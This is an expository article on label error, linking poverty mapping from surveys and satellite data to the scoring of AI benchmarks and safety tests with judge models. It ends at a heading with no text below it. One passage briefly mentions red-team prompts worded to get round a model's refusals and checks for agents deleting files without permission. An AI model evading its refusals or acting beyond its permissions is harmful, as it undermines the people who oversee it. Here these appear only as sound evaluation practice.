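# Evaluating models on noisy labels: measurement error in poverty mapping and AI safety evaluation

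## Poverty maps, AI benchmarks and the labels they are scored against

A poverty map shows estimated living standards for small areas of a country, such as districts, villages or grid squares. Governments and aid agencies use these maps to decide where money goes. An AI benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers and safety testers use benchmarks to find out what an AI model can do and how often it misbehaves.

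Poverty maps and AI benchmarks both depend on *labels*, the recorded values that a model learns from or is scored against. For a poverty map, the label is usually a figure from a household survey. For a benchmark, it may be an entry in an answer key, a human rating or the verdict of a second AI model. The label stands in for a *true value* that usually nobody observes, such as how well off a village is or whether an answer is correct. Labels are sometimes wrong, and wrong labels distort a score in ways that depend on how the errors arose. Development economists have worked on this problem for decades, longer than people who evaluate AI systems, and can correct some of its effects.

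### What surveys, censuses and registers contain

Most of what governments know about poverty comes from household surveys, in which interviewers visit a random sample of homes and ask about income, spending, work, schooling and health. *Poverty Mapping* (Ziulu, Meckler and colleagues, 2022) puts the cost of one survey in the World Bank's main series, the Living Standards Measurement Study, at about $1.7 million. Most countries run such surveys no more than a few times a decade, according to *Equitable AI* (2025), a paper on gender in poverty models. A 2015 World Bank study cited in *Poverty Mapping* found that, of the 155 countries whose poverty the Bank tracks, 29 had no poverty figure for 2002 to 2011 and 28 had only one.

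Even a good survey gives little information about any one place. Suppose interviewers reach 10,000 households in a country of 1,000 districts, ten in each, and that 40 percent of the households in one district are poor. The *direct estimate* for that district, which is the poverty rate among the ten households interviewed there, has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so a result anywhere from 10 to 70 percent would not be unusual. Real surveys do worse, because interviewers visit households in clusters to save on travel, and many districts have no cluster. The World Bank's guidelines, *Small Area Estimation for Poverty Mapping*, give Mexico as an example. Every two years, Mexico's income survey supports estimates for the nation, the 31 states and Mexico City. Mexican statisticians must also produce figures for every municipality every five years, which the survey alone cannot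 supply.

Census-takers visit every household but ask each one only a few questions, such as who lives there, how much schooling they have and what the floor is made of. They rarely ask about consumption, because measuring it takes a long interview. Brazil's 2000 census was a partial exception, with one question about the income of every household head and a longer set of income questions for one household in eight.

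Administrative registers are the files that agencies keep for their own work, such as tax returns, benefit rolls and school enrolments. They are cheap and often recent, but they cover only the people an agency deals with. Where most people work informally, the tax office deals with few of the poor.

### Consumption and assets

Economists usually define poverty by *consumption*, the value of what a household eats and uses over some period, including what it grows for itself. A household is poor if its consumption per person falls below a monetary poverty line. Interviewers measure consumption by asking about long lists of foods and other goods, then attaching prices to the answers.

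An *asset index* is a cheaper substitute for the consumption figure. The interviewer asks whether the household owns a television or a car, what kind of toilet it has and how many rooms are in the home, and a set of weights turns the answers into one score. The score does not always track consumption. A family that loses its harvest may eat half as much this month and still own the same radio. For this reason, *Global poverty estimation using private and public sector big data sources* treats its asset index more as an indicator of economic status than as a strict measure of poverty.

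### From census to satellite

The older way to fill in the map is *small-area estimation*, which combines a survey with a census or other data that cover more places. Elbers, Lanjouw and Lanjouw published the best-known version in *Micro-level estimation of poverty and inequality* (2003), and the World Bank used their method by default for over fifteen years. The statistician uses the survey to regress consumption on variables that the census also covers, such as schooling and housing, then applies the regression to every household in the census. Regression predictions bunch around the average, so counting the predictions below the poverty line would miscount the poor. The method therefore adds random draws to the predictions to restore the spread of real consumption, and repeats this many times.

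Brazil's census is unusual in recording incomes, which allowed Elbers, Lanjouw and Leite to test the method's estimates in nearly 1,000 municipalities of the state of Minas Gerais. According to Ziulu and colleagues, the study found the estimates close to the recorded incomes.

The method needs a census taken close to the survey, usually within three to five years, and many countries have no such census, so researchers turned to other data. Blumenstock, Cadamuro and On (2015) interviewed fewer than a thousand mobile-phone subscribers in Rwanda, fitted a model that predicted their wealth from their calling records, and applied it to about 1.5 million subscribers. Jean and colleagues (2016) used daytime satellite images of five African countries. They had too few survey villages to train an image model from scratch, so they first trained it to predict nighttime brightness, for which data are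 plentiful, and then used what it had learned to predict consumption and assets. Yeh, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Using publicly available satellite imagery and deep learning to understand economic well-being*, trained models on asset wealth in about 20,000 African villages. Chi and colleagues (2022) combined satellite, phone-network and Facebook data to estimate wealth in all low- and middle-income countries.

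Officials used an early version of the estimates by Chi and colleagues to inform cash transfers in Nigeria during the COVID-19 pandemic, before the work was published in a journal. The World Bank's guidelines mention this use and warn that such methods lacked an accurate estimate of their noise.

### How a map is made, and what R-squared measures

In *Beyond Point Predictions*, Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026) mapped poverty in Africa using what is now the usual method. They took their labels from the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), whose interviewers work in clusters, each roughly a village or an urban neighbourhood. They scored every household on the International Wealth Index, which runs from 0 (none of the listed assets) to 100 (all of them), and averaged the scores within each cluster. This gave about 70,000 labelled places in 38 countries, from around 1990 to 2020.

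As input for their predictions, they assembled a series of daytime and night-time satellite images for each cluster, covering a square 6.72 km across centred on the cluster's published position. *Shedding light on development* explains that the survey's staff shift these positions to protect privacy, by up to 2 km for urban clusters and up to 5 km for rural ones, with a few rural ones shifted by up to 10 km. Because the square extends only 3.36 km from its centre to each side, it always contains the true position of an urban cluster but may miss that of a rural one.

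They then trained a neural network on the pairs of images and labels. They split the clusters into five parts, using three to train the network, one to calibrate its margins of error and one to test it, and rotated the parts. They kept the parts geographically separate because overlapping images in different parts would make the test too easy. The fitted model then predicted wealth for every populated square of the continent, including those that no interviewer had visited.

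Map-makers usually sum up the test in one number, R-squared:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{sum of squared gaps between label and prediction}}{\text{sum of squared gaps between label and average label}}$$

R-squared compares a model's error with the error from guessing the average everywhere. A model that matches every label scores 1, one that does only as well as the average scores 0, and one that does worse has a negative score. In *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring*, Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026) checked how well one census estimates the results of the next, about ten years later. The R-squared was 0.42 in Malawi. In Mozambique it was −0.71, so using the old census gave larger errors than guessing the new national average everywhere.

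Some papers report the squared correlation, r², instead of R-squared. It measures only how closely predictions and labels follow a straight line, so it does not penalize a model whose predictions are all ten points too high. On the same data, r² is never lower than R-squared. Zheng and colleagues report an R-squared of 0.63 and an r² of 0.68 for their Africa-wide model.

Pettersson and colleagues reach an R-squared of 0.75, near the top of the range of 0.56 to 0.76 that they found in eight recent papers. Even so, the typical error is half the standard deviation of wealth across clusters. For the median cluster, the range that should contain surveyed wealth nine times in ten is 28.7 points wide. A range that wide, centred on the average, runs from households with basic floors and few durable goods to households with televisions and refrigerators.

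All these figures are for assets. Maps of consumption are less accurate, which is a problem because official poverty lines refer to consumption. In *Microlevel structural poverty estimates for southern and eastern Africa*, Tennant, Ru and colleagues (2025) tried to address this in four countries by predicting *structural* poverty, which is roughly the consumption expected of a household given its assets. Their model explained 72 to 78 percent of the variation between clusters when it was trained on data from all four countries, and 40 to 54 percent in a country left out of the training data. It did this well partly because expected consumption excludes month-to-month swings, which satellites can't detect.

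The main reason assets are easier to predict than consumption is probably that surveys measure assets well and assets change slowly, according to Agrilinks' *Measuring economic well-being from space*. If so, some of the gap in scores between asset maps and consumption maps comes from the labels. A model could predict a village's true assets and true consumption equally well and still score lower on consumption because the consumption labels are noisier.

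### The surveys behind the labels

The DHS supply most of the labels for this kind of map. In *Written evidence* to a committee of the British Parliament, Abdel Ghany (2026) counts more than 450 of these surveys in over 90 countries since 1984. They mainly cover health, from child mortality to HIV. They contain no income or consumption figures, so map-makers who use them predict an asset index, even if they would have preferred another measure.

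For forty years the US Agency for International Development (USAID) paid for the programme, and in later years a contractor called ICF ran it. USAID's support ended in February 2025, according to the DHS Program. The US government cancelled a contract worth about $237 million that was due to run until 2029. According to Abdel Ghany, the cancellation affected about 60 planned surveys, including surveys already in progress for 25 countries. For several months researchers could not request data for new projects.

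In July 2025 the Gates Foundation provided $39 million, and Bloomberg Philanthropies added $4 million. PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026) reports six new datasets in the six months to May 2026 and 15 surveys underway, although as late as September 2025 Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud, in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, thought it unlikely that anyone would collect new DHS data. But the Gates grant ends in June 2028, and the programme is still looking for donors. It has also shrunk, and the discontinued activities Abdel Ghany lists include methodological research, which helps map-makers learn how far to trust their labels. A United Nations task force plans to report on long-term solutions in March 2027.

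### Where AI evaluations get their labels

The DHS Program's staff recently had to evaluate their own AI tool for drafting survey reports. PRB describes a test in which the tool wrote a first draft of a 16-chapter report. The draft was 86 percent accurate when compared with the published report for Lesotho, which the developers had kept out of the tool's training data. Because the published report served as the answer key, if it contained a mistake, a draft that was correct on that point would have been scored as wrong.

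Many AI benchmarks work this way. MMLU, for years one of the most widely quoted, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Students found many of the questions in practice exams online. A model's score is the share of questions for which its answer matches the answer key.

For programming tasks, evaluators usually run *unit tests*, short programs that check whether other code behaves as it should. SWE-bench gives a model reported problems from real open-source projects to fix. The evaluator applies the model's change and runs tests, including some that came with the developers' own fix. If they pass, the problem counts as solved. The tests check particular behaviours, so a bad fix can pass if its errors affect only other behaviours. Tests can also reject a good fix because it lacks a detail that the task never mentioned. Safety testers use similar scripts on AI agents, for example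 to check afterwards whether an agent deleted a file without permission.

Essays, medical advice and conversation have no answer key or unit tests. Evaluators can instead pay people to rate each answer or choose the better of two. Raters disagree with one another, and collecting their ratings is slow and expensive, as survey interviewing is.

Evaluators increasingly use a *judge*, an AI model or a simpler classifier that labels another model's output. To test whether a model refuses dangerous requests, for example, testers might write several hundred requests for help with things like making weapons or committing fraud. They send each one to the model many times, often with added wording meant to get round its refusals, and store the replies. This can produce tens of thousands of replies, too many for people to read, so the testers give the judge each request and reply along with a written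 standard, and the judge marks the reply harmful or acceptable. The model's failure rate is the share of replies marked harmful. Careful testers also have people label a few hundred of the replies to see how often the judge agrees with them. HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests published in 2024, came with a classifier trained to act as the judge.

Where survey data run out, poverty mappers check one model against another, much as AI evaluators do. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken et al., 2022) predicted the consumption of about 5 million phone subscribers in Togo. Average predictions for the country's prefectures could be compared with survey figures, and the correlation was 0.92. For the smaller cantons, the predictions were compared with a poverty map inferred from satellite images, and the correlation was 0.84. This second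 result is reassuring only to the extent that the two models don't make the same mistakes.

### True value, label and prediction

Three symbols keep the quantities apart. Take a village on a poverty map and a multiple-choice question in a benchmark.

- $Y$ is the true value: the average wealth index of all the households in the village, or the option that is in fact correct.
- $G$ is the label: the average over the two or three dozen households that interviewers visited, or the option in the answer key.
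- $S$ is the prediction: the wealth index that the model computes from satellite images, or the option that the AI model picks.

The notation needs a small adjustment for a safety test with a judge, because the model produces a reply rather than an estimate. $S$ is the reply, $Y$ is 1 if the reply is really harmful and 0 if not, and $G$ is the judge's verdict on the same scale. The testers report the average of $G$, but they want to know the average of $Y$. What "really harmful" means depends on the written standard, so $Y$ is best understood as the verdict that competent people would reach under that standard with enough time and information.

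Papers on poverty mapping often manage with two symbols. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud, for instance, write $Y$ for the survey's wealth index and treat it as the truth. This suits their purpose, which is to repair errors in the prediction, but it leaves no way to write down an error in the survey. With three symbols, R-squared over a set of villages $i$ is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (G_i - S_i)^2}{\sum_i (G_i - \bar{G})^2}$$

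where $\bar{G}$ is the average label. $Y$ does not appear in it. A model that got every village exactly right would still score below 1 wherever the survey was wrong, just as a model that answers every exam question correctly loses marks wherever the key is wrong.

Economists' methods for handling label errors mostly correct an average over many villages or the slope of a regression. AI evaluators need averages too, but they also want to know whether a particular model is safe enough to release and which of two models is safer, even though the judge may be more lenient with one of them. Do corrections designed for averages and regressions also work for evaluating AI systems?

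## Identifying the kind of error in survey and administrative data

Economists correct estimates for label errors with formulas that assume a particular kind of error. The US National Cancer Institute's primer *Measurement Error* warns that when the assumption is badly wrong, the corrected estimate can be further from the truth than the uncorrected one. Before choosing a formula, an evaluator therefore needs to know whether the errors average zero, whether they change with the true value, and whether they differ between the groups being compared. The evaluator also needs to consider how the label is used, because an error that distorts a slope when the label is an explanatory variable may not distort it when the label is the outcome.

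### Classical error

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much a household's consumption affects the height of its children. As before, $Y$ is the true value, here consumption, and $G$ is the figure in the survey. Let $H$ be height, with

$$H = \alpha + \beta Y + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ stands for everything else that affects height and is unrelated to consumption. The researcher wants $\beta$ but can't observe $Y$, so she regresses $H$ on $G$ instead. If the error is *classical*, then $G = Y + u$, where $u$ averages zero and is unrelated to $Y$ and $\varepsilon$. The slope she gets, in a large sample, is

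$$b = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(H,G)}{\operatorname{var}(G)} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(\beta Y,\,Y+u)}{\operatorname{var}(Y+u)} = \beta \times \frac{\operatorname{var}(Y)}{\operatorname{var}(Y)+\operatorname{var}(u)}$$

The last fraction is the label's *reliability*, the share of its variance that comes from the true value. If true consumption has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.5, reliability is 1/1.5, or 0.67, and she finds two-thirds of the real effect. Noise spreads the households out along the horizontal axis without changing their children's heights, so the fitted line flattens, which statisticians call *attenuation*. Surveying more households doesn't help, because the estimate still converges on the wrong value. The econometrician Jerry Hausman (2001), in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*, recalls naming attenuation the "Iron Law of Econometrics" at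 MIT, because estimates are so often smaller than expected.

Now let consumption be the outcome. A government pays cash transfers $T$ to some households, and the researcher regresses recorded consumption on them. If $Y = \alpha + \beta T + \varepsilon$, the slope is

$$\frac{\operatorname{cov}(T,\,Y+u)}{\operatorname{var}(T)} = \beta$$

The noise raises some recipients' recorded consumption and lowers others', and it cancels on average. It makes the slope estimate less precise and lowers the R-squared. If transfers explain 30 percent of the variation in true consumption, they explain only 20 percent of the variation in recorded consumption, because the noise increases the total variance from 1 to 1.5. A low R-squared is therefore not evidence that the slope is wrong.

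Noise distorts poverty rates even when it leaves averages and slopes unbiased. If true consumption follows a bell curve and the poverty line lies one standard deviation below the average, 16 percent of households are poor. With the same noise as before, the survey would put 21 percent below the line, because noise widens the distribution and pushes more households past any point in its tail.

Sampling error in survey clusters is close to the classical model because it comes from the random draw of households. If households within a village have a standard deviation of 15 points on the wealth index, an average over 25 of them has a standard error of $15/\sqrt{25} = 3$ points, and an average over three has a standard error of 8.7. If the true village averages have a standard deviation of 20 points, reliability is 0.98 with 25 households per village and 0.84 with three. Interviewing more households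 reduces sampling error, but not mistakes that most respondents make in the same direction.

### Mean-reverting error

Respondents often overstate low values and understate high ones. Measure $Y$ and $G$ as distances from their averages, and suppose that

$$G = 0.8Y + u$$

where $Y$ has a variance of 1 and $u$ is independent noise with a variance of 0.1. A household one unit above the average appears, before noise, only 0.8 units above it, and a household one unit below appears 0.8 units below.

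When this label is the outcome, every slope shrinks to 0.8 of its true size. A transfer that raises consumption by $100 appears to raise it by $80, where the classical rule predicts no bias at all. When the label is the explanatory variable, its covariance with height is $0.8\beta$ and its variance is $0.64 + 0.1 = 0.74$, so the slope is

$$b = \frac{0.8}{0.74}\,\beta = 1.08\,\beta$$

The estimate is now too large, because squeezing the households together along the horizontal axis raises it by more than the spread from the noise lowers it. With a compression factor of 0.8, this happens whenever the noise variance is below $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$.

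A researcher who assumes classical error makes the estimate worse. The correction for classical error divides the slope by the label's reliability, which here is 0.64/0.74, or 0.86. This raises the slope from 1.08 to 1.25, so an estimate that was 8 percent too high becomes 25 percent too high. Economists' usual remedy, an *instrument*, produces the same overestimate. An instrument is a variable $Z$ that moves with the true value but is unrelated to the noise in the label and to the other causes of the outcome. The method divides $\operatorname{cov}(H,Z)$ by $\operatorname{cov}(G,Z)$. The result would be $\beta$ under classical error, but here it is $\beta/0.8$, because the instrument removes the noise but not the compression.

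### The Tanzanian experiment

Mean reversion is hard to detect in consumption data because no one records what a family really ate. *Methods of Household Consumption Measurement through Surveys* (Beegle, De Weerdt and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in Tanzania that got around this problem. The researchers randomly assigned eight questionnaires among about 4,000 households in 168 villages and urban neighbourhoods, with three households per questionnaire in each place. Five questionnaires asked people to recall their consumption, over periods from a week to a "usual" month and with food lists of 11 to 58 items. Two asked the household to keep a diary for two weeks.

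The eighth questionnaire served as the benchmark. Individual household members kept their own diaries for two weeks, with daily visits from a local assistant and visits every other day from an interviewer. The records covered harvests, gifts, food fed to animals and who was present at meals. This method cost almost ten times as much per household as a recall interview. Because questionnaires were assigned to households at random, and every interviewer used all eight equally often, differences in recorded consumption should come from the questionnaires.

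The other seven questionnaires all recorded less consumption than the benchmark. In figures from *What Does Variation in Survey Design Reveal*, by Gibson, Beegle and colleagues (2013), typical consumption was about 6 percent lower with the long food list and a seven-day recall, and about 22 percent lower with the 11-item list. To look for mean reversion, they averaged log consumption by place and questionnaire, then regressed each cheaper questionnaire's averages on the benchmark's. Classical error would give a slope of 1, but the seven slopes ranged from 0.42 to 0.66.

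Those slopes probably exaggerate the problem. Each benchmark average comes from three households, so it contains a lot of sampling noise, and noise in an explanatory variable flattens a slope however well the outcome is measured. If log consumption within a village has a standard deviation of 0.6, which is a guess, sampling alone contributes 0.12 of the benchmark averages' variance of 0.324. Their reliability would then be 0.63, and even a flawless questionnaire would produce a slope of 0.63. Gibson and colleagues also point out that three of the cheaper questionnaires gave averages with a lower variance than the benchmark, which purely classical error can't cause. But the largest gap was 17 percent, and with 168 places a gap that size could easily arise by chance.

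Their other test is more convincing because it uses individual households. They estimated how food's share of spending falls as log consumption per person rises. The slope was −0.056 in the benchmark data and significantly steeper, from −0.084 to −0.100, with three of the cheaper questionnaires. Once they controlled for household composition, the slope was significantly steeper with six of the seven. They then simulated different kinds of error to see which could produce this pattern. Random error in food consumption made the slope flatter. Errors that shrank with household size couldn't make it steep enough without also changing another coefficient, which had stayed the same in the survey data. Mean-reverting error, much stronger for food than for other goods, reproduced both results. In the version published in 2015, Gibson, Beegle and colleagues add that the pattern is strongest among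 rural households.

Beegle and colleagues found that recall questionnaires fell short of the benchmark by more among poorer households. This fits mean reversion less well, since mean reversion should produce the largest shortfall among the rich. The error seems to depend on the questionnaire, the kind of good and the household. An analyst who suspects mean reversion in another country's survey has good reason to check for it, but shouldn't use a factor of 0.5 from Tanzania to correct it.

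### Checking earnings against records

Earnings are easier to check, because employers and tax offices keep records. In 1983 a research team interviewed 418 workers at one large American manufacturer and compared their answers with the company's payroll, then returned four years later. *Measurement Error in Cross-Sectional and Longitudinal Labor Market Surveys* (Bound, Brown and colleagues, 1989) reports the results, along with a second comparison that matched about 3,400 people's answers in a national survey to their Social Security records.

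At the manufacturer, errors in reported earnings made up 15 to 30 percent of the total variance, depending on the year. If the errors had been classical, a regression with earnings as an explanatory variable would have understated the effect of earnings by the same 15 to 30 percent. The actual understatement was 8 to 24 percent, because the errors were negatively correlated with true earnings, which compressed reported earnings and offset part of the attenuation. When earnings were the outcome, this compression made estimated effects 10 to 17 percent too small. Workers were much worse at remembering events, and reported barely a third of the unemployment spells in the company's files.

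Reliability depends on the population in which it is measured. Workers at one unionized firm earn similar amounts, so the same amount of error makes up a larger share of the variance there than in the whole country. In the earlier example, with a noise variance of 0.5, reliability falls from 0.67 to 0.33 if the variance of the true values is 0.25 instead of 1. The same applies to a judge that rates the harmfulness of AI replies on a scale. If testers measure its reliability on replies that range from harmless to appalling, the figure will be too high for a set of only borderline replies.

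*Measurement error in survey data* (Bound, Brown and Mathiowetz, 2001) reviewed the wider literature and found that errors were often negatively correlated with true values. For some years, mean-reverting error in reported earnings seemed settled.

### When the record is wrong too

Most of these studies treated the record as the truth. If the record is noisy, that assumption can make survey answers look mean-reverting when they are not. Suppose every survey answer is perfect, so $G = Y$, while the record is $R = Y + v$ with classical noise $v$. The slope from regressing $G$ on $R$ then equals the reliability of the record. With a reliability of 0.8, a perfect survey would appear to compress earnings by a fifth. The three-household averages in Tanzania create the same problem. It also arises when AI evaluators check a judge against severity scores from a single hurried human rater, because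 noise in those scores will make the judge seem to compress the scale.

Administrative data contain errors partly because researchers sometimes match records to the wrong person. *Measurement Error and Misclassification* (Kapteyn and Ypma, 2007) allowed for such mismatches in Swedish data, and most of the apparent mean reversion in the survey errors disappeared. *Earnings dynamics and measurement error in matched survey and administrative data* (Hyslop and Townsend, 2019) likewise found that survey errors in other matched data were mean-reverting only when it assumed the administrative reports were correct.

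Bollinger, Jenkins and colleagues (2025), in *Errors in survey and administrative data on employment earnings*, applied a fuller model to tax records linked to surveys of nearly 6,000 people each in Austria and the United Kingdom. In their model, a survey answer may be correct, contain ordinary error, or contain a further error such as a mismatch between the period the question covers and the tax year. A tax record may be correct, be wrong, or belong to someone else. They estimate that about 3 percent of records belonged to someone else, and that 43 percent of the remaining records in Austria and 32 percent in the UK contained some error. Mean reversion in the survey answers was close to zero.

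Their estimates show how a few wrong links can cause such large errors. In Austria, typical true earnings were about €23,000 a year, while the typical wrongly linked record showed less than €2,000. A worker who truthfully reports €23,000 but is linked to such a record appears to earn very little and to overstate it twelvefold. Overall, the tax data were less reliable than the survey, with reliability of 0.65 for the tax data and 0.80 for the survey in Austria, and 0.74 and 0.82 in the UK.

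These results also rest on assumptions, because nobody in either country observed true earnings. The model assumes that errors are independent and normally distributed, and that there is no error in the roughly 3.5 percent of cases where survey and record agree almost exactly. *Modelling Errors in Survey and Administrative Data on Employment Earnings* (Jenkins and Rios-Avila, 2020) varied the share of people assumed to have error-free earnings, and some of its estimates changed. The case for mean reversion in earnings is weaker than it looked in 2001, but no one has ruled it out.

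A survey and an administrative record can differ without either being wrong. *Are Earnings Inequality and Mobility Overstated?* (Gottschalk and Huynh, 2006) compares tax records, which cover all jobs, with an American survey that asks about at most two. Gottschalk and Huynh don't treat either source as the truth, because what counts as true earnings may depend on the question being studied. They could match only 77 percent of their sample, since some people gave no valid Social Security number, so the comparison excludes the rest.

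### Labels from the wrong place or the wrong year

Survey programmes deliberately add position error when they shift the published locations of clusters to protect privacy. The wealth figure for each cluster stays the same, but a researcher who uses the published location matches that figure to satellite data for a different place.

The effect depends on how sharply the landscape changes over distance. Suppose the satellite measure is night-time brightness, and its values at the true and published positions have a correlation of 0.8. If the true position is in a bright town centre, the published one will usually be somewhere darker, and if the true position is in a dark field, the published one will usually be somewhere brighter. The overall spread of brightness stays about the same. The error is therefore mean-reverting, and the slope of wealth on brightness shrinks to 0.8 of its true size.

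In *Privacy Protection, Measurement Error, and the Integration of Remote Sensing*, Michler, Josephson and colleagues (2022) used confidential household locations from six African countries to test how shifting them affects estimates of the weather's effect on harvests. They represented each location in ten ways, from the exact position to the whole administrative area, and linked each version to nine weather data sets. Two of the four researchers prepared the 90 data sets, and the other two analysed them without knowing which was which. The shifts that survey programmes now use made little or no difference on average, because most weather grids are so coarse that a shifted household stays in the same cell or moves to one with similar weather. Some finer grids were more sensitive. The choice of weather data mattered a great deal. For one spot on one day, one source gave at most 5 mm of rain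 and another at least 47 mm.

This is more reassuring for research on weather than for poverty maps. Rainfall changes over tens of kilometres, but poor farms can lie within two kilometres of a prosperous market town, and the satellite images used for mapping are detailed enough to show the difference.

Old data create another kind of mismatch. A census may have been right on the day and wrong ten years later. Write the present truth as $Y = G + e$, where $G$ is the old figure and $e$ is the change since. If the change averages zero and is unrelated to where a village started, this is *Berkson error*, in which the label is smoother than the truth. It reverses the classical rules. As an explanatory variable the label gives the right slope, because

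$$\frac{\operatorname{cov}(\beta Y,\,G)}{\operatorname{var}(G)} = \beta\,\frac{\operatorname{var}(G)}{\operatorname{var}(G)} = \beta$$

Old census figures can mislead badly when researchers use them as an outcome. If a cash programme began after the census, the figures show no effect. Group averages hide effects too. If a researcher assigns every household the average consumption of its district, recipients and non-recipients within a district get identical labels, and the programme seems to have done nothing. Predictions from a regression also tend to vary less than the true values, which matters when researchers use a poverty map to judge a programme.

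Real change is rarely this simple. Growth shifts the average, and if poor villages catch up with rich ones, the change is related to the starting point and the Berkson rules no longer hold. In Mozambique, one census predicted the next less accurately than the new national average did, so neither set of rules would be safe there. Registers such as benefit rolls also go out of date between updates, some records more than others, because agencies learn of some people's changes sooner.

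### Errors that differ between groups, and yes/no labels

*Differential error* varies between the groups being compared. In Tanzania, Beegle and colleagues found that under-reporting was especially large in illiterate households, and that recall questionnaires missed more in households with more adults, probably because one person can't know what everyone else bought and ate. A comparison of literate and illiterate households therefore mixes any real gap in consumption with a gap in reporting. If literate households record 95 percent of their consumption and illiterate households 80 percent, illiterate households will appear to consume 16 percent less even when the two groups are equally well-off. Collecting more data with the same questionnaire would not reveal the mistake.

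Changing the method between surveys also distorts comparisons over time. In El Salvador, a longer and more detailed questionnaire gave average consumption 31 percent higher than a short one. In South Africa, recorded food spending fell between 2000 and 2005 while fewer people said they went hungry. Researchers mostly attribute this contradiction to a switch from recall to diaries. Jed Friedman, one of the researchers behind the Tanzanian experiment, advises evaluators to keep a flawed questionnaire for the whole of a study rather than change to a better one halfway. AI developers who replace their judge between two versions of a model face the same problem, but they can easily score the old replies again with the new judge. Using the same judge throughout still doesn't make the comparison fair if that judge scores one model's style of reply more leniently.

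Errors in a yes-or-no label can't be classical. The only possible mistakes are recording a poor household as not poor and recording one that isn't poor as poor, so the error is always negatively related to the truth. Suppose a survey correctly classifies 90 percent of poor households and wrongly classifies 10 percent of the others as poor. *Youden's J*, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, is then 0.8. Every difference between groups is multiplied by that factor, so a programme that cuts poverty by ten percentage points appears to cut it by eight. An AI judge that marks replies harmful or acceptable shrinks the gap between two models in the same way, as long as its error rates are the same for both.

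Misclassification in a yes/no explanatory variable also attenuates the slope. Misclassified outcomes are a particular problem in probit and logit, the standard regressions for yes/no outcomes. Hausman reports simulations in which misclassifying as few as 2 percent of cases led to significant bias, even in large samples. Researchers can estimate the slope together with the false-positive and false-negative rates, provided the two rates add up to less than 1, but the results then depend heavily on choosing the right mathematical form for the probabilities.

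### When two errors move together

When two variables are measured with error, correcting only one can make an estimate worse. For decades economists have found that small farms harvest more per hectare than large ones, and some have used the finding to argue for land reform. Abay, Abate and colleagues (2019), in *Correlated non-classical measurement errors, ‘Second best’ policy inference*, asked how much of the pattern comes from farmers' reporting mistakes.

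At harvest time in Ethiopia, government experts measured one plot per wheat farmer with compass and rope, then cut and weighed the wheat from a random four-by-four-metre square. A few months later, interviewers asked the farmers how big the same plot was and how much they had harvested from it. On the smallest plots, farmers overstated the area by 150 percent on average and the harvest by 250 percent. On plots above one hectare, they understated the area by about a quarter. Rounding was one likely cause, since many farmers count land in days of ploughing with oxen and grain in sacks. Farmers who overstated their land also tended to overstate their harvest.

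A 0.1-hectare plot that produces 280 kg of wheat has a yield of 2,800 kg per hectare. If the farmer doubles both the area and the harvest when reporting them, the errors cancel and the yield is still right. If a researcher then replaces the reported area with the measured one but keeps the reported harvest, the calculated yield doubles to 5,600 kg per hectare. Farmers overstate most on small plots, so correcting only the area makes small plots look far more productive than they are. Correcting only the harvest makes any plot whose area the farmer overstated look both larger and less productive than it is.

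Their 2018 discussion paper of the same title shows how much these errors can distort estimates. When both area and harvest were measured, a plot twice as large had a yield about 7 percent lower, a difference that chance could explain. When both came from farmers' reports, the drop was 12 percent. It was 37 percent with measured area and reported harvest, and 33 percent with reported area and measured harvest. Correcting only one quantity therefore gave a much less accurate estimate than correcting neither. AI evaluators could have the same problem if they take two scores from one judge, such as helpfulness and harmfulness, and the judge gives long replies higher scores on both. Replacing only one of the scores with careful human ratings might distort the relationship between them further.

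A more accurate measurement can also be the wrong one for a research question. Abay, Bevis and Barrett distinguish farmers who misreport the size of a plot from farmers who misperceive it. A farmer who believes a plot is larger than it is will buy fertilizer for the larger size. To explain that purchase, a researcher needs to know the farmer's mistaken belief, but measuring with a compass and rope gives only the plot's actual size.

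### Matching the remedy to the error

The best way to classify an error is with a *validation sample*, a set of cases with both the ordinary label and a trusted one. In a regression of the label on the trusted value, a slope near 1 is consistent with classical error, and a slope below 1 suggests mean reversion or Berkson error. The reverse regression has a slope of 1 under Berkson error. Repeating both regressions within each group shows whether the error is differential. These checks assume that the trusted value contains little noise. The tax records in Austria and the UK did not meet this assumption. Bound, Brown and Mathiowetz recommend drawing the validation sample at random from the main survey, because errors among people who are easy to check may not resemble errors in general.

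Without trusted values, repeating a measurement can reveal random noise, but not a bias that recurs each time. This method also requires errors to be independent between rounds. *The Extent of Measurement Error in Longitudinal Earnings Data* (Bound and Krueger, 1989) found that errors in reported earnings were correlated from one year to the next, so asking the same person twice makes a survey look more reliable than it is. A judge that evaluates the same AI reply twice is likely to repeat its mistakes too.

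Bounding a slope requires less information about the error than correcting it exactly. Under classical error, the ordinary regression gives a slope that is too small. Swapping the two variables and inverting the result gives one that is too large, and the true slope lies between them. The ratio of the smaller to the larger equals R-squared, so with an R-squared of 0.3 the upper bound is more than three times the lower. These bounds can fail under mean-reverting error. In the earlier example, even the lower bound was 8 percent too high. A researcher who has reason to think the compression factor lies between 0.8 and 0.9 can still bound an effect on the outcome. An apparent gain of $80 would then mean a true gain of $89 to $100.

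| Kind of error | Effect when the label is the explanatory variable | Effect when the label is the outcome | Usable remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Slope shrinks in proportion to reliability | No bias in the slope; lower precision and R-squared | Instrument, repeat measure, validation sample, or bounds from swapping the variables |
| Mean-reverting | Slope may shrink or grow | Slope shrinks | Validation sample, or bounds from a plausible range of compression; instruments and repeat measures leave a bias |
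| Berkson | No bias in a linear regression | Slope biased, often toward zero | None needed for an explanatory variable; validation sample for an outcome |
| Differential | Bias in either direction | Real gap mixed with a gap in errors | Validation sample in every group |
| Yes/no misclassification | Slope shrinks | Gaps between groups shrink by Youden's J | Validation sample large enough to estimate both error rates |
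| Correlated errors in two variables | Bias in either direction | Bias in either direction | Validation sample with trusted values for both variables; correct both or neither |

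## Finding wrong labels in AI benchmarks

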